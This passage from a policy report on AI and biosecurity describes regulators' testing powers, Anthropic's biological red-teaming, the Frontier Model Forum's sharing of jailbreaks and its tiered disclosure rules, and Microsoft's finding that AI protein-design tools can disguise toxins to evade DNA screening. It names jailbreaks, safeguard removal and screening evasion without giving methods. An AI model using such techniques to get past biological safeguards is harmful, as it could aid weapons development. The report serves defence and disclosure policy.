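- evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an interface or to the source code
- require a developer to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model
- fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher

The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million. Refusing access to a model is itself an offence. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

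These powers are wider than those of UK AISI or CAISI, but they let the Commission investigate models, not approve them before release. It can evaluate a model when the developer's documents leave doubt about whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the panel of independent scientists that advises the AI Office. UK AISI may well see a new model before the Commission does, simply because the developer sent it.

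The Act leaves a larger gap for biological AI models. Its strictest duties apply only to general-purpose models, which, under the Commission's guidelines, can normally generate language, or images or video from text. Evo 2 generates DNA sequences, and its training took about a fifth of the operations that would trigger the presumption of systemic risk. The Act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research. The EU therefore has hardly any control over tools that could help an expert design something new, while its firmest control is over chatbots, which may help a novice with planning.

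The AI Office also needs the expertise to use its powers. In 2025 the Commission offered about €9 million for outside help with safety testing and devoted one of the six contracts to CBRN risk. This is a sensible start, but the office will need its own biologists to judge whether a developer's evidence is sound.

### China and the international network

China also has compulsory rules. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register if their service could influence public opinion. The assessment focuses on forbidden political content, discrimination and similar matters. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which China's cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025, warns that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Its first edition advises developers to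 keep sensitive data on those subjects out of training. The framework is not binding, and there is little public evidence of how well Chinese companies follow it. This also matters outside China, because some of the best open models are Chinese.

Japan, Singapore, Canada, Australia and South Korea also have AI safety institutes. Their published work deals mainly with subjects other than biological risk, such as how well safeguards work in different languages.

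These institutes belong to an international network, which the United States launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with nine other members, including the UK and the EU. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science and has published a list of key practices and open questions about measuring AI systems. Members ran three rounds of joint tests between late 2024 and mid-2025, none of them about biology. The tests covered factual accuracy, performance in several languages, and whether agents would leak private information or assist with fraud and cyberattacks.

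It makes sense to start with other subjects, because a shared set of biological questions would be an information hazard in every country that held a copy, while ten governments can compare answers in Japanese and Swahili without security clearance. Pairs of governments that already exchange intelligence have worked on biology instead. The UK and US institutes agreed in April 2024 to work together, and later that year they jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The American testers gave the models questions about practical biology research and let them use specialist software. Both institutes treated the results as preliminary because they had little time for testing.

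Cooperation with the EU is likely to be harder. The AI Office would benefit from CAISI's methods, but CAISI is also supposed to resist foreign regulation it considers burdensome, and American officials may see the AI Act that way.

### Voluntary or compulsory access

| | UK AISI | CAISI (now CAISSI) | EU AI Office | China's cyberspace regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Ministers' decision | Commerce secretary's decision | AI Act | 2023 rules on generative AI |
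| Right of access | None; relies on agreements | None; relies on agreements | Can demand information and access to a model | Many public services must pass an assessment before launch |
| Biological work | Question sets, laboratory and uplift studies, attacks on safeguards | Model evaluations; benchmarks from contractors | Supervises developers' CBRN assessments; buys in testing expertise | Little known; national guidance mentions biological weapons |
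| Funding | About £60 million a year | About $10 million a year | About €9 million offered for outside safety testing in 2025 | No comparable public figure |
| What it publishes | Mostly combined results that don't name the models | No new assessments, as of November 2026 | Rules and guidance; developers' full reports stay private | Rules and lists of registered services |

The argument for voluntary access is that it can be arranged faster and go deeper than access required by law. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and took more than five years to gain enforcement powers over models like those behind ChatGPT. CAISI could renegotiate its agreements in months. Developers have also given British and American testers access that lawmakers might not have thought to require, such as unreleased prototypes and daily contact with engineers. Governments can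 contribute classified knowledge, and would probably be more reluctant to do so if the developer expected to face them in court.

Goodwill from companies isn't enough, however, because in the American system the government can lose interest as easily as a developer can. CAISI ended up with no permanent director and no new publications without any company breaking an agreement. No public rule sets out who would decide what to do, or how soon, if CAISI's testers found that a model gave serious help with a biological weapon.

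For this reason, Panjabi (2026) argues in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official* that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that governments should agree on clear triggers for action before a crisis. That seems right regardless of how testers get access. A trigger could be a result on an agreed test, and the response could range from a private warning to a delay in release. UK AISI and CAISI could both adopt triggers under their existing agreements, though a company would be free to ignore a request for delay.

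Compulsory duties can also be undone. The American reporting duty was created by one president's executive order, so another president could revoke it with his own, and did. The European duties are more durable because they are in legislation, which the Parliament and the member states would have to amend. Even if the AI Office never opens an investigation, developers have to assess CBRN risk and record their findings, which officials can request later.

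The strongest objection to the European approach is that a company could avoid it by keeping a model out of Europe. Most companies will probably comply, because they would otherwise lose a large market. But if one withheld its model instead, that would do little to protect Europeans, since a pathogen made elsewhere with the model's help could still spread to Europe.

Governments do not yet have voluntary or compulsory access to most biological AI models from universities and small laboratories. These developers have no agreement with CAISI, and their models mostly fall outside the AI Act's strictest rules. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), treats these models and the biological data used to train them as separate problems from chatbots. Governments have a form of leverage over the data that they lack over published models, because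 they fund much of the research that produces the data and can attach conditions before anyone trains on it.

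## What have AI developers agreed to tell one another?

Six leading AI companies have agreed that they may warn one another about dangerous abilities and weak safeguards in their models. They signed the agreement in March 2025, but the idea goes back to a study of biological risk that Anthropic ran in 2023, before any government had opened an institute to test AI models.

### Anthropic's biological red-teaming

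Over six months, Anthropic and biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours testing whether its model would give harmful biological information, such as help with designing or acquiring a weapon. They first worked out what would count as dangerous. An attacker usually has to combine many accurate pieces of information, so a single alarming answer is weak evidence of danger. The experts then learned to question and jailbreak the model through a secure interface that lacked the public product's monitoring. Anthropic also developed quantitative tests of the model's capabilities.

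Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (July 2023) gives the general findings. Models sometimes produced accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge. This was rare in most areas studied but frequent in others, and larger models seemed more capable. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could help an attacker work faster than with the internet alone and complete some tasks that would otherwise be impossible. It thought these effects were probably small at the time but growing fairly fast, and could become a real danger within two to three years.

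That forecast has proved only partly correct. By 2025, leading developers could no longer rule out such help, but the Active Site trial found no clear sign of it in the laboratory.

Anthropic also described two remedies. Simple changes to training helped the model distinguish harmful from harmless uses of biology, and classifiers made it harder to collect the series of expert answers an attacker would need. The company had already added both to its public model.

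Anthropic kept the details of its findings private because they were highly sensitive. The published account contains no scores and identifies neither the experts nor the areas in which the model did well. Other developers' models probably had similar abilities, but they couldn't learn from the published account where to look. Anthropic therefore shared the details with governments and other developers. It also announced that it was "piloting a responsible disclosure process" through which developers could report risks and remedies to each other. It called for independent bodies that would run national security tests and could handle sensitive information.

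Almost nothing else about the pilot is public. There is no public list of the companies or agencies that took part, and no public record of what Anthropic told them, whether they told it anything in return, or whether anyone changed a model as a result. The pilot may have been a working exchange between several companies, or little more than a series of briefings by one.

### From the pilot to a signed agreement

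On 21 July 2023, five days before Anthropic published its findings, leading AI companies made similar voluntary commitments at the White House. These included testing their systems for biosecurity and cybersecurity risks and making it easier for outsiders to find and report flaws. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) also lists information sharing among the areas they covered.

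Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on the same day Anthropic published its findings. The Forum's founding mandate was to create secure ways for companies, governments and others to share information about AI risks. In October the four companies said they were developing a responsible disclosure process for vulnerabilities, potentially dangerous capabilities, and the remedies for both. Their joint announcement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), says some members had already made discoveries relevant to national security that could serve as a case study. This description fits Anthropic's biological work, although the announcement doesn't name it.

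The British government published its paper that same month, shortly before the Bletchley Park summit. The paper listed practices that developers could adopt but did not require any of them. It suggested that developers give governments the most information and give one another less, mainly general lessons from risk assessments and capability tests and some details of safety incidents. The government expected companies to share general lessons more readily than facts about a particular model, which might be commercially sensitive. It also warned against giving some firms privileged access to information that would help them compete. It suggested that a government could collect sensitive information and pass it to the industry in aggregated or anonymous form.

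Aggregation would work better for some findings than for others. If a government told developers that several new models could help with a certain kind of laboratory work, each developer could test its own model for that ability. But an engineer who has to block a jailbreak needs the jailbreak itself, preferably on the day somebody finds it, so developers needed a direct channel to one another for flaws like this.

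It took them another 17 months to agree on one. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024, and the Forum spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers to define what companies could share and set up legal protections. In the meantime, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on threats, the Forum helped them notify researchers at other companies. This was a cautious start, since both companies were making the material public anyway, while a full agreement had to cover findings that companies would never publish.

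### What the agreement covers

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, from 28 March 2025, reports that every member had signed. In May 2026 the members were Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement concerns risks to national security and public safety, including CBRN threats and advanced cyberattacks. Members may share three categories of information:

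- vulnerabilities, such as a jailbreak that gets past a model's biological safeguards, or a way of corrupting the data a model learns from
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including information about who might be responsible and how they work
- capabilities of concern, such as an ability that could contribute to the development of a biological weapon

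The last category could give the earliest warning. Leading developers build similar models within months of each other, so a dangerous ability that appears in one company's model will probably soon appear in others. A warning would give the other companies' safety teams time to test for it before release.

The published definitions don't clearly cover all dangerous users. Someone who breaks through a safeguard counts as a threat because they are manipulating the model. But a trained scientist might get help with weapons research by asking ordinary-looking questions that no filter stops. Anthropic's five cases from September 2026 involved scientists who had used Claude for research of possible value to a weapons programme. If Anthropic bans such a person, they can open an account with a competitor, and the published terms don't make clear whether Anthropic may warn that competitor.

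The three categories also leave out remedies, although both Anthropic's pilot and the October 2023 plan included them. Members have evidently shared some anyway, because the Forum later listed improved safety protocols among what they had exchanged.

A company that receives information may use it for nine purposes, which the Frontier Model Forum set out in May 2026:

| Permitted use | What the company may do |
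|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve its detection of threats and build profiles of attackers |
| Safe development of models | Adjust training to close known safety gaps, for instance with artificial examples |
| Incident response | Prepare procedures for particular threats |
| Model evaluations | Improve its safety tests and red-teaming |
| Safeguards | Strengthen its defences against known attacks |
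| Safety research | Study how to develop and test models safely |
| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring and detection | Look for unusual behaviour, unauthorised access and possible misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and repair flaws in its own systems |

Suppose one member finds and shares a jailbreak that extracts biological advice from its model. A second member could try the jailbreak on its own model, retrain its classifier to block it, add it to future tests and watch for users who attempt it. The nine purposes cover all of these uses, but they do not cover telling the first member's customers that their supplier has weak safeguards.

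Other cases are harder to judge. A company might use shared examples to make its classifier more accurate, so that it blocks more dangerous questions and fewer harmless ones. This improves safety, but it also makes the product more attractive to biologists, who might switch from a competitor. The published terms do not specify who would decide whether such a use is allowed.

The agreement seems to allow members to share information without requiring it, so a member could apparently share nothing and still comply. The Forum calls the agreement voluntary, and the published terms set no deadline and don't require members to report any particular finding or fix a flaw after a warning.

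The Forum has also built what it calls a legal and technical architecture to keep exchanges secure and confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with competition law, but it hasn't published the details. A company that describes how an attack got past its filters also reveals something about how the filters work. The limits on use probably provide much of the protection for intellectual property, because they allow a competitor to use this information to protect its own model but not to copy the design for commercial ends.

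### Why warning a competitor can raise antitrust questions

Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) prohibits rival companies from agreeing to limit competition, for example by fixing prices or holding back products. Exchanging information can also limit competition, even without an explicit agreement. If every developer knew the others' planned release dates and prices, each could delay its own model or raise its prices with little fear of losing customers.

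A safety warning can easily include this kind of information. For example, a company might tell its rivals that an unreleased model is unusually good at virology and that the company will delay its release for three months to build better safeguards. The company has then disclosed a release date along with a capability of concern, and its rivals know from the date that they can take longer over their own models.

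Limits on content can keep commercially sensitive information out of these exchanges. American regulators took this approach to computer security in a 2014 policy statement, which Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes as a useful model. The statement said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. It covered technical material, such as signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, not prices, costs, customers, output or business plans. Details of a jailbreak fit this approach well, but the abilities of an unreleased AI model fit it less well because they reveal what a competitor will soon be able to sell.

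Limits on use are meant to keep a warning, once a company has received it, out of commercial decisions, so that each company still decides for itself what to release and how much to charge. These limits can't make an executive forget what a rival has said, so it also matters who receives the information. The Forum says that it brings together the teams who work directly on technical solutions to the risks. A safety engineer who learns of a jailbreak has less opportunity to misuse it commercially than a head of product would.

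Uncertainty about antitrust law has already limited some sharing. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, a Bloomberg report carried by Hindustan Times, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum in April 2026 to share information about Chinese companies that they accused of copying their models by distillation (training a new model on an existing model's answers). People familiar with the matter said the three were limiting what they shared because they didn't know what antitrust guidance allowed.

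Distillation is somewhat relevant to biosecurity, because a copied model may lack the safeguards that stop the original from helping someone create a deadly pathogen. But the companies also have a large financial interest in preventing it. US officials estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. A regulator has more reason to be suspicious when three rivals work together against cheaper competitors than when they exchange jailbreaks. The caution over distillation is therefore weak evidence that antitrust law also prevents developers from warning one another about biological risk.

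### The argument over an exemption

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI publicly disagreed about whether AI companies need an exemption from antitrust law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow development of its most advanced models until safety work caught up, and he wanted a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

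Current and former antitrust officials were also sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests and compared them to "moat digging", meaning they could protect large companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for cooperation on safety and invited developers to bring him specific concerns. Jonathan Kanter, who held the same post under President Biden, said that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

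These assurances cover safety work, such as sharing information about threats and flaws, but may not cover an agreement to slow down AI development. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, explains that a court could see a joint slowdown as an agreement among competitors to restrict output or innovation, which the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, is meant to stop. Existing legal protections for joint research would only partly cover such an agreement.

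Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed an antitrust exemption only for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* cites a Bloomberg source who said the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports only that the senators had tried to add it.

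Critics think any antitrust exemption would favor the largest companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request a ruse. According to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies also feared that a waiver would strengthen the biggest developers. The debate was still going on in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law was enough.

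The case for exempting warnings about biological risk looks weak. The Forum's members have shared information since 2025 without an exemption, and officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations have said that the law permits real safety cooperation. The companies would probably gain more from written guidance on borderline cases, such as what they may say about an unreleased model. The Justice Department is reportedly considering new guidance, and companies can already ask it to review a specific plan. But guidance only tells companies what the government intends to do, and it would not stop a customer or competitor from suing. If fear of such lawsuits turned out to be keeping companies quiet, a narrow exemption like the one Banks and Schiff proposed would make more sense.

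### What the members report

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress report from February 2026, says that members had shared information of the agreed kinds, including security flaws and collections of jailbreaks, and that this had "supported firms' efforts" to make their models safer. By May, the Forum was claiming "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". This is a stronger claim, since a company can receive support for its efforts without improving anything. The Forum gave no example of an improvement in either case.

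It says it has used the agreement to develop resources for handling dual-use prompts about biological and cyber risks. These include documents on emerging practice for how models should answer and sets of questions for testing them.

Such resources could narrow the wide spread in refusal rates that Wintermute and colleagues found on routine biology tasks. Some of that spread may exist only because each company set its limits without seeing anyone else's. If all six companies set the same limits, however, a researcher whose legitimate question was refused by one could no longer turn to a competitor. Guidance that leaves the final decision to each company is safer for such researchers and carries less antitrust risk.

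The February report promised more information about these resources later in the year. It also announced plans to pilot voluntary sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other developers of frontier models, and to set up further channels to governments and others as needed. Some of the tools the Forum wants to share are too hazardous to publish. In May the Forum was still working to bring in other companies and exploring how to share with governments. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, a list that runs to the end of July 2026, includes several later papers on biological risk but no announcement that the pilot with outside companies had begun.

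In November the Forum proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks. According to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the scale resembles the system security engineers use to score software flaws and is based on how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. Anthropic had already drafted a severity scale with partner companies.

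A common scale would help companies decide which warnings to deal with first, but the Forum's draft covers only cyber risks. A biological version would be harder to write because it would have to rate how much a jailbroken model's answers would help someone make a weapon, and specialists disagree about that.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a separate body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but the executive order to provide it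 did not win enough support within the Trump administration. A standard for reporting incidents could fill a gap in the Forum's agreement, which seems to let each member decide whether to report anything. Nobody has yet said how the new body would enforce its standards.

### Can outsiders tell whether sharing works?

The only evidence that the agreement has made models safer comes from the companies that signed it and the organisation they fund. The Forum's two accounts of the results don't include the number of warnings or any case in which one company's warning led another to repair a biological safeguard. Readers therefore can't tell from what it has published whether the companies have had hundreds of useful exchanges or a handful of trivial ones.

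Outside tests offer only indirect evidence of whether sharing works. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave runs, reports large differences in how well four leading models resisted attack, including between Forum members. If the agreement had already spread the best protections to all its members, these gaps should have been smaller. But they don't prove that sharing has failed, because the weaker companies might have done even worse without it, and a warning is useful only if the recipient spends time and money on a repair.

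The agreement also leaves out important developers, including SpaceXAI and the Chinese companies that make some of the best open models. An attacker whom the members block can try one of these companies' models instead. Adding these companies would also be risky, because each new participant could leak a working jailbreak. American companies would be especially reluctant to share ways around their safeguards with the Chinese developers they accuse of copying their models. Simple warnings about dangerous abilities might be easier to share with them, since these need not include a method.

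University groups that make biological AI models are also outside the agreement, and they may need different help. Most of the vulnerabilities that Forum members exchange are ways around safeguards, which few biological models have. A small group would benefit more from learning which abilities to test for before publishing a model. The Forum could provide that information by extending the agreement's third category to these groups.

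The agreement also leaves out governments, which makes it narrower than Anthropic's original idea. In 2023 the company briefed governments as well as other developers, and wanted independent testers to act as intermediaries. Two years later, the Forum limited sharing under the agreement to its members. A member can still report its own flaws to UK AISI or CAISI separately. But no government automatically sees what the companies tell one another, so governments might not notice if three companies reported the same weakness. Several proposals for a government clearing house would address this gap.

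The Forum argues that the scheme works because its scope is narrow. Companies will share less, it says, if they fear that a disclosure will bring a regulatory penalty, help a competitor or expose them to a lawsuit. A short list of serious risks also means that the engineers who can fix a problem get the information they need without searching through irrelevant reports. On this view, it is better to start with six companies that trust each other than with thirty that share nothing important.

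This is a good reason to keep the contents of warnings secret, and perhaps also the names of the companies that send them. If the names were published, a company that reported many of its own flaws could look less safe than one that reported none. But the argument doesn't justify withholding totals. The Forum could publish how many warnings its members sent in a year, how many concerned biology, and how many led at least one recipient to fix a flaw. None of these figures would help an attacker or identify a company.

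Totals would still depend on the members' own reports. UK AISI could check more reliably, because it already tests several companies' systems and handles dangerous details. If the Forum gave it a sample of the biological jailbreaks that members had shared, AISI could try them on the other members' models a few months later and publish only the proportion that still worked. A high proportion would show that many of the flaws members had been warned about were still unfixed, but a low one would not prove that sharing had led to the repairs, since companies also find flaws themselves.

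## How can a dangerous finding be shared without spreading the hazardous detail?

Testers who find a dangerous ability or a weak safeguard usually divide the finding into parts and give each part only to the people who need it. For example, the public might learn that a model outscored specialists on a biology test, while only the developer and a government see the questions. People disagree about which parts are dangerous, who should decide, and how outsiders can check a claim when the evidence is secret.

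### How true information can do harm

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazards" for the risks of spreading true information. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) distinguishes several forms that the information can take, three of which matter most in biology.

Specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint for a nuclear weapon, create a data hazard. A general idea can create an idea hazard even without the details, because a capable person can work out the rest. Sometimes showing that something is possible is enough to create a hazard. After the first atomic bomb exploded, every government knew that such a project could succeed.

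An attention hazard arises when someone points to an idea or fact that is already public. An attacker has many possible ways to do harm and doesn't know which would work, so a short list of promising ones saves a lot of searching. "It's already on the internet" is therefore an incomplete defence of a chatbot's answer, though Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all replied in roughly those terms when scientists told the New York Times about alarming chatbot answers.

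Defenders can create the same hazard. Bostrom notes that the better they identify their own worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy. Testing can also produce new dangerous information, much as a country's military research can end up arming its opponents.

Hiding information can also backfire, because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the secret is valuable and try harder to discover it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Blacking out the name of a virus in a report on a biological test could have a similar effect. It is often safer to write the report so that it doesn't need the name.

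Bostrom catalogued the harms that information can cause, but he did not try to measure how common they are or weigh them against the benefits of information, so his categories aren't enough to decide what to publish. Attention hazards are especially hard to limit, since almost any public discussion of biosecurity, including a debate about its budget, draws some attention to biological weapons. A more practical test is how much a statement would add to what an attacker could already find easily.

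### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum proposed rules for reporting the results of biological safety tests. The rules draw on expert discussions the Forum held and reflect its member companies' early thinking. Under the proposal, information goes to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it will not create an information or attention hazard.

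| Tier | Who receives the information | What belongs in it |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | The research question, the field of biology, the type of test, who took part, which models the testers used\*, sample tasks\*, the method of analysis\*, the main findings\*, the methods and results of any public benchmark, and the study's limitations |
| Trusted networks | Relevant government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, key suppliers and go-betweens | Full threat models\*, detailed methods, detailed analysis of the results\*, and how the testers enhanced the model\* |
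| Private | Those responsible for protecting the model, such as its developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific weaknesses\*, training data and private question sets |

\* The tier may depend on the result.

The public tier is meant to let readers judge a test's quality. They need to know, for instance, whether the participants were virologists or students, how humans scored on the same questions, and whether the study was large enough to detect an effect. The Forum also wants testers to publish at least one sample question from each benchmark (a standard set of questions), after removing hazardous details such as the name of a virus.

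The trusted tier contains information that other specialists need to repeat or improve a test. A threat model describes how a particular kind of attacker could use AI to cause harm, so a complete one is close to an attack plan. The Forum would keep the most severe threat models mostly private, even from trusted specialists.

The specialists disagreed about whether to publish enhancements, the extra tools or training that testers give a model to find out what it can do at its best. Many wanted these methods made public because a score means little if nobody knows how hard the testers tried. Others worried that attackers would copy the methods. The Forum put the details in the trusted tier but suggested that testers could publish the number of hours they spent or their general approach.

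The private tier covers information that would let someone exploit a specific model by a specific method. Testers may tell a trusted network that they found a weakness, as long as they don't reveal the model or the method. They can share the full details more widely once the developer has fixed the weakness, or after a set period (the Forum's example is 12 months).

A time limit stops a developer from keeping a weakness secret indefinitely by never fixing it. It works badly for open models, however, because copies people have already downloaded will be no safer after 12 months. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra says her team found that removing the safeguards from such models was "pretty trivial and low-cost". When safeguards are that easy to remove, keeping the method secret achieves little, and it matters more to be careful about sharing what the model can do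 without them.

Of the 18 kinds of information the Frontier Model Forum lists, eight may move to another tier depending on the result. For example, testers should normally name the model they tested, but naming one with an unrepaired flaw would direct attackers to it. The Forum's advice on models already on the market is inconsistent. It recommends naming them, partly so that outside security experts can help with the problem, but elsewhere advises against naming any model with an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. The second rule seems better when the developer can repair the flaw in a few weeks, because outside experts could contribute little in that time and naming the model would leave it exposed until the repair.

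The tiers also seem to forbid telling other developers about a specific weakness, but ten days later the Forum's members signed an agreement that lets them do so. The tiers and the agreement are consistent if a developer whose model may have the same weakness counts as someone who needs the details to act.

### An invented example

Suppose a company tests its chatbot on 200 private questions about failed experiments with baker's yeast. Ten specialists average 40%, and the chatbot scores 55%. Yeast is harmless, but working with a dangerous microbe would require similar troubleshooting skills, so the company uses the test as a safe substitute.

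Under the Forum's rules, the company would publish the chatbot's name, both scores, the specialists' backgrounds and a sample question. It would also give an overall level of risk and warn that a written test can't measure practical skill. Another developer in the company's trusted network would learn enough to build a similar test: how the company wrote and marked the questions, which kinds of problem the chatbot solved best, and what software it could use. A government agency would receive the same information, and possibly the 200 questions if it needed to run the test itself. The company would not share details of the training data that made the chatbot good at yeast biology.

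Suppose the testers also discover that wording a request a certain way gets the chatbot to answer questions its safeguards should block.

| | The chatbot beats the specialists | The test also exposes a weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The chatbot's name, the scores, a sample question and the study's limitations | No details of the weakness before the repair, and the scores only if they do not identify the chatbot |
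| Another developer | Detailed methods and analysis | The same, plus a warning that testers got past a model's safeguards, without the model's name or the wording |
| A government | Detailed methods and analysis, and the questions if it needs them | The same, plus the chatbot's name and the wording if the agency has a part in the response |

The other developer's engineers know to look for a weakness, but not where, and the same wording may work on their model. If both companies belong to the Forum, the first can send them the wording under the information-sharing agreement. Otherwise, they may have to wait for the repair or for the end of the 12 months.

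If the company has named the chatbot in every earlier public report and suddenly leaves the name out, attentive readers will guess why. The company could avoid this by delaying the whole report until after the repair. A testing body that covers several companies could instead combine results from many models without naming any of them, as UK AISI often does.

Less would also become public if the score crossed one of the company's capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that researchers might then publish little more than the overall level of risk.

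### The DNA screening study

Microsoft scientists faced this problem in autumn 2023. Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, was preparing a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether AI tools for designing proteins could disguise known toxins well enough to evade the screening software used by companies that make DNA to order. The tools could do this in computer simulations. They were open source, so others could have made the same discovery.

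According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, the first outsiders to learn of it were the leaders and senior scientists of two DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. The suppliers ran the disguised sequences through their own screening software, which missed them. Horvitz and Wittmann then showed their findings to a few trusted contacts, including biosecurity officials at the White House. One official called it the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, a computer security term for a flaw that defenders don't know about and have had no time to fix.

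The team also borrowed its procedure from computer security, setting up a small emergency response group to confirm the flaw, prepare a repair, and tell the rest of the industry once it was ready. Jake Beal, a scientist at BBN, the research arm of the defence company RTX, kept asking whom they could safely tell. He said there was "no point in trying to erect a door behind" people who had the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within hours, and the group decided that they were already close enough to the problem to include.

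Horvitz, Wittmann and two of their partners described the rest of the process on Microsoft Research's podcast.

| When | Who learned of the flaw | What they received |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | Two DNA suppliers | Disguised sequences to test against their software |
| Soon afterwards | A few trusted contacts, some of them in government | The first written findings |
| About July 2024 | Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the DNA suppliers' industry body | An account of the flaw, details of the repair and directions to the updated software |
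| December 2024 | The public | A preliminary paper without much of the sensitive information |
| October 2025 | The public | A fuller paper in *Science*, with a way to apply for the rest |

The main screening systems had a first patch within a week or two, Wittmann recalled, long before the finding was published. That patch had been developed against a single toxin, so the group tested whether it worked more generally, using 72 proteins of concern and hundreds or thousands of disguised versions of each. The group worked confidentially for ten months, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, until it distributed the improved patch to DNA suppliers worldwide.

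*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that the patches greatly improved detection of the disguised proteins most likely to keep their original function, though some sequences still escaped. The researchers estimated by computer which proteins would still work, so the study can't show how many of the missed sequences were dangerous.

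The design tools have also kept improving. James Diggans of Twist, who also chairs the consortium, noted that the tools in the study were already two years old when the paper appeared, and he would like someone to repeat the exercise every six months. An outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought that predicting which newly invented proteins are dangerous would be a significant challenge in the future.

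Wittmann estimated that the team spent a year and a half to two years deciding what to publish. Some experts the team consulted thought that nobody should ever share such information, because it could lead to a catastrophe. Others said it was necessary for building defences. The peer reviewers at *Science* then asked for some of the sensitive details the team had left out.

The team resolved this by asking, for each item, how much easier its publication would make things for someone who could already use the open tools. On that test a good deal of the information proved safe enough to publish, so the final paper contains much more than the preliminary one. Three things still seemed too helpful to an attacker:

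- the disguised sequences
- the same sequences with a record of which ones the software had caught
- the computer code that produced them

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, now controls access to all three. Applicants need a legitimate reason for wanting the data, and either a link to a recognisable institution or a good explanation for not having one. A committee reviews the requests, and the arrangement has no end date. Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS, said that most people should be able to get access. She added that the committee will give its reasons to anyone it rejects, and that they can dispute those reasons.

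The IBBIS process is more open than the Forum's trusted tier in that it lets strangers apply, whereas the Forum's rules are written for researchers who already belong to a trusted network. A sceptical scientist at a little-known university could therefore check the study without knowing anyone at Microsoft. But somebody has to run and pay for the committee for as long as the data matter, and anyone it approves could still leak a copy.

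The long delay did little to protect the screening systems, since DNA suppliers had the fix more than a year before the full paper appeared. The delay happened mainly because there was no procedure for publishing such a study. The next team could move faster by copying what this one did. Alexanian hopes that IBBIS can help AI developers warn the right people before they publish.

But other teams may find this harder. This flaw was in software that its owners could update, and the companies that needed the patch already worked together on biosecurity through a consortium of more than 40 members, so the discoverers could reach most of them in one meeting. When an open AI model has a dangerous ability, there is no comparable group to notify, and there may be nothing to patch.

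### Limiting access to biological data

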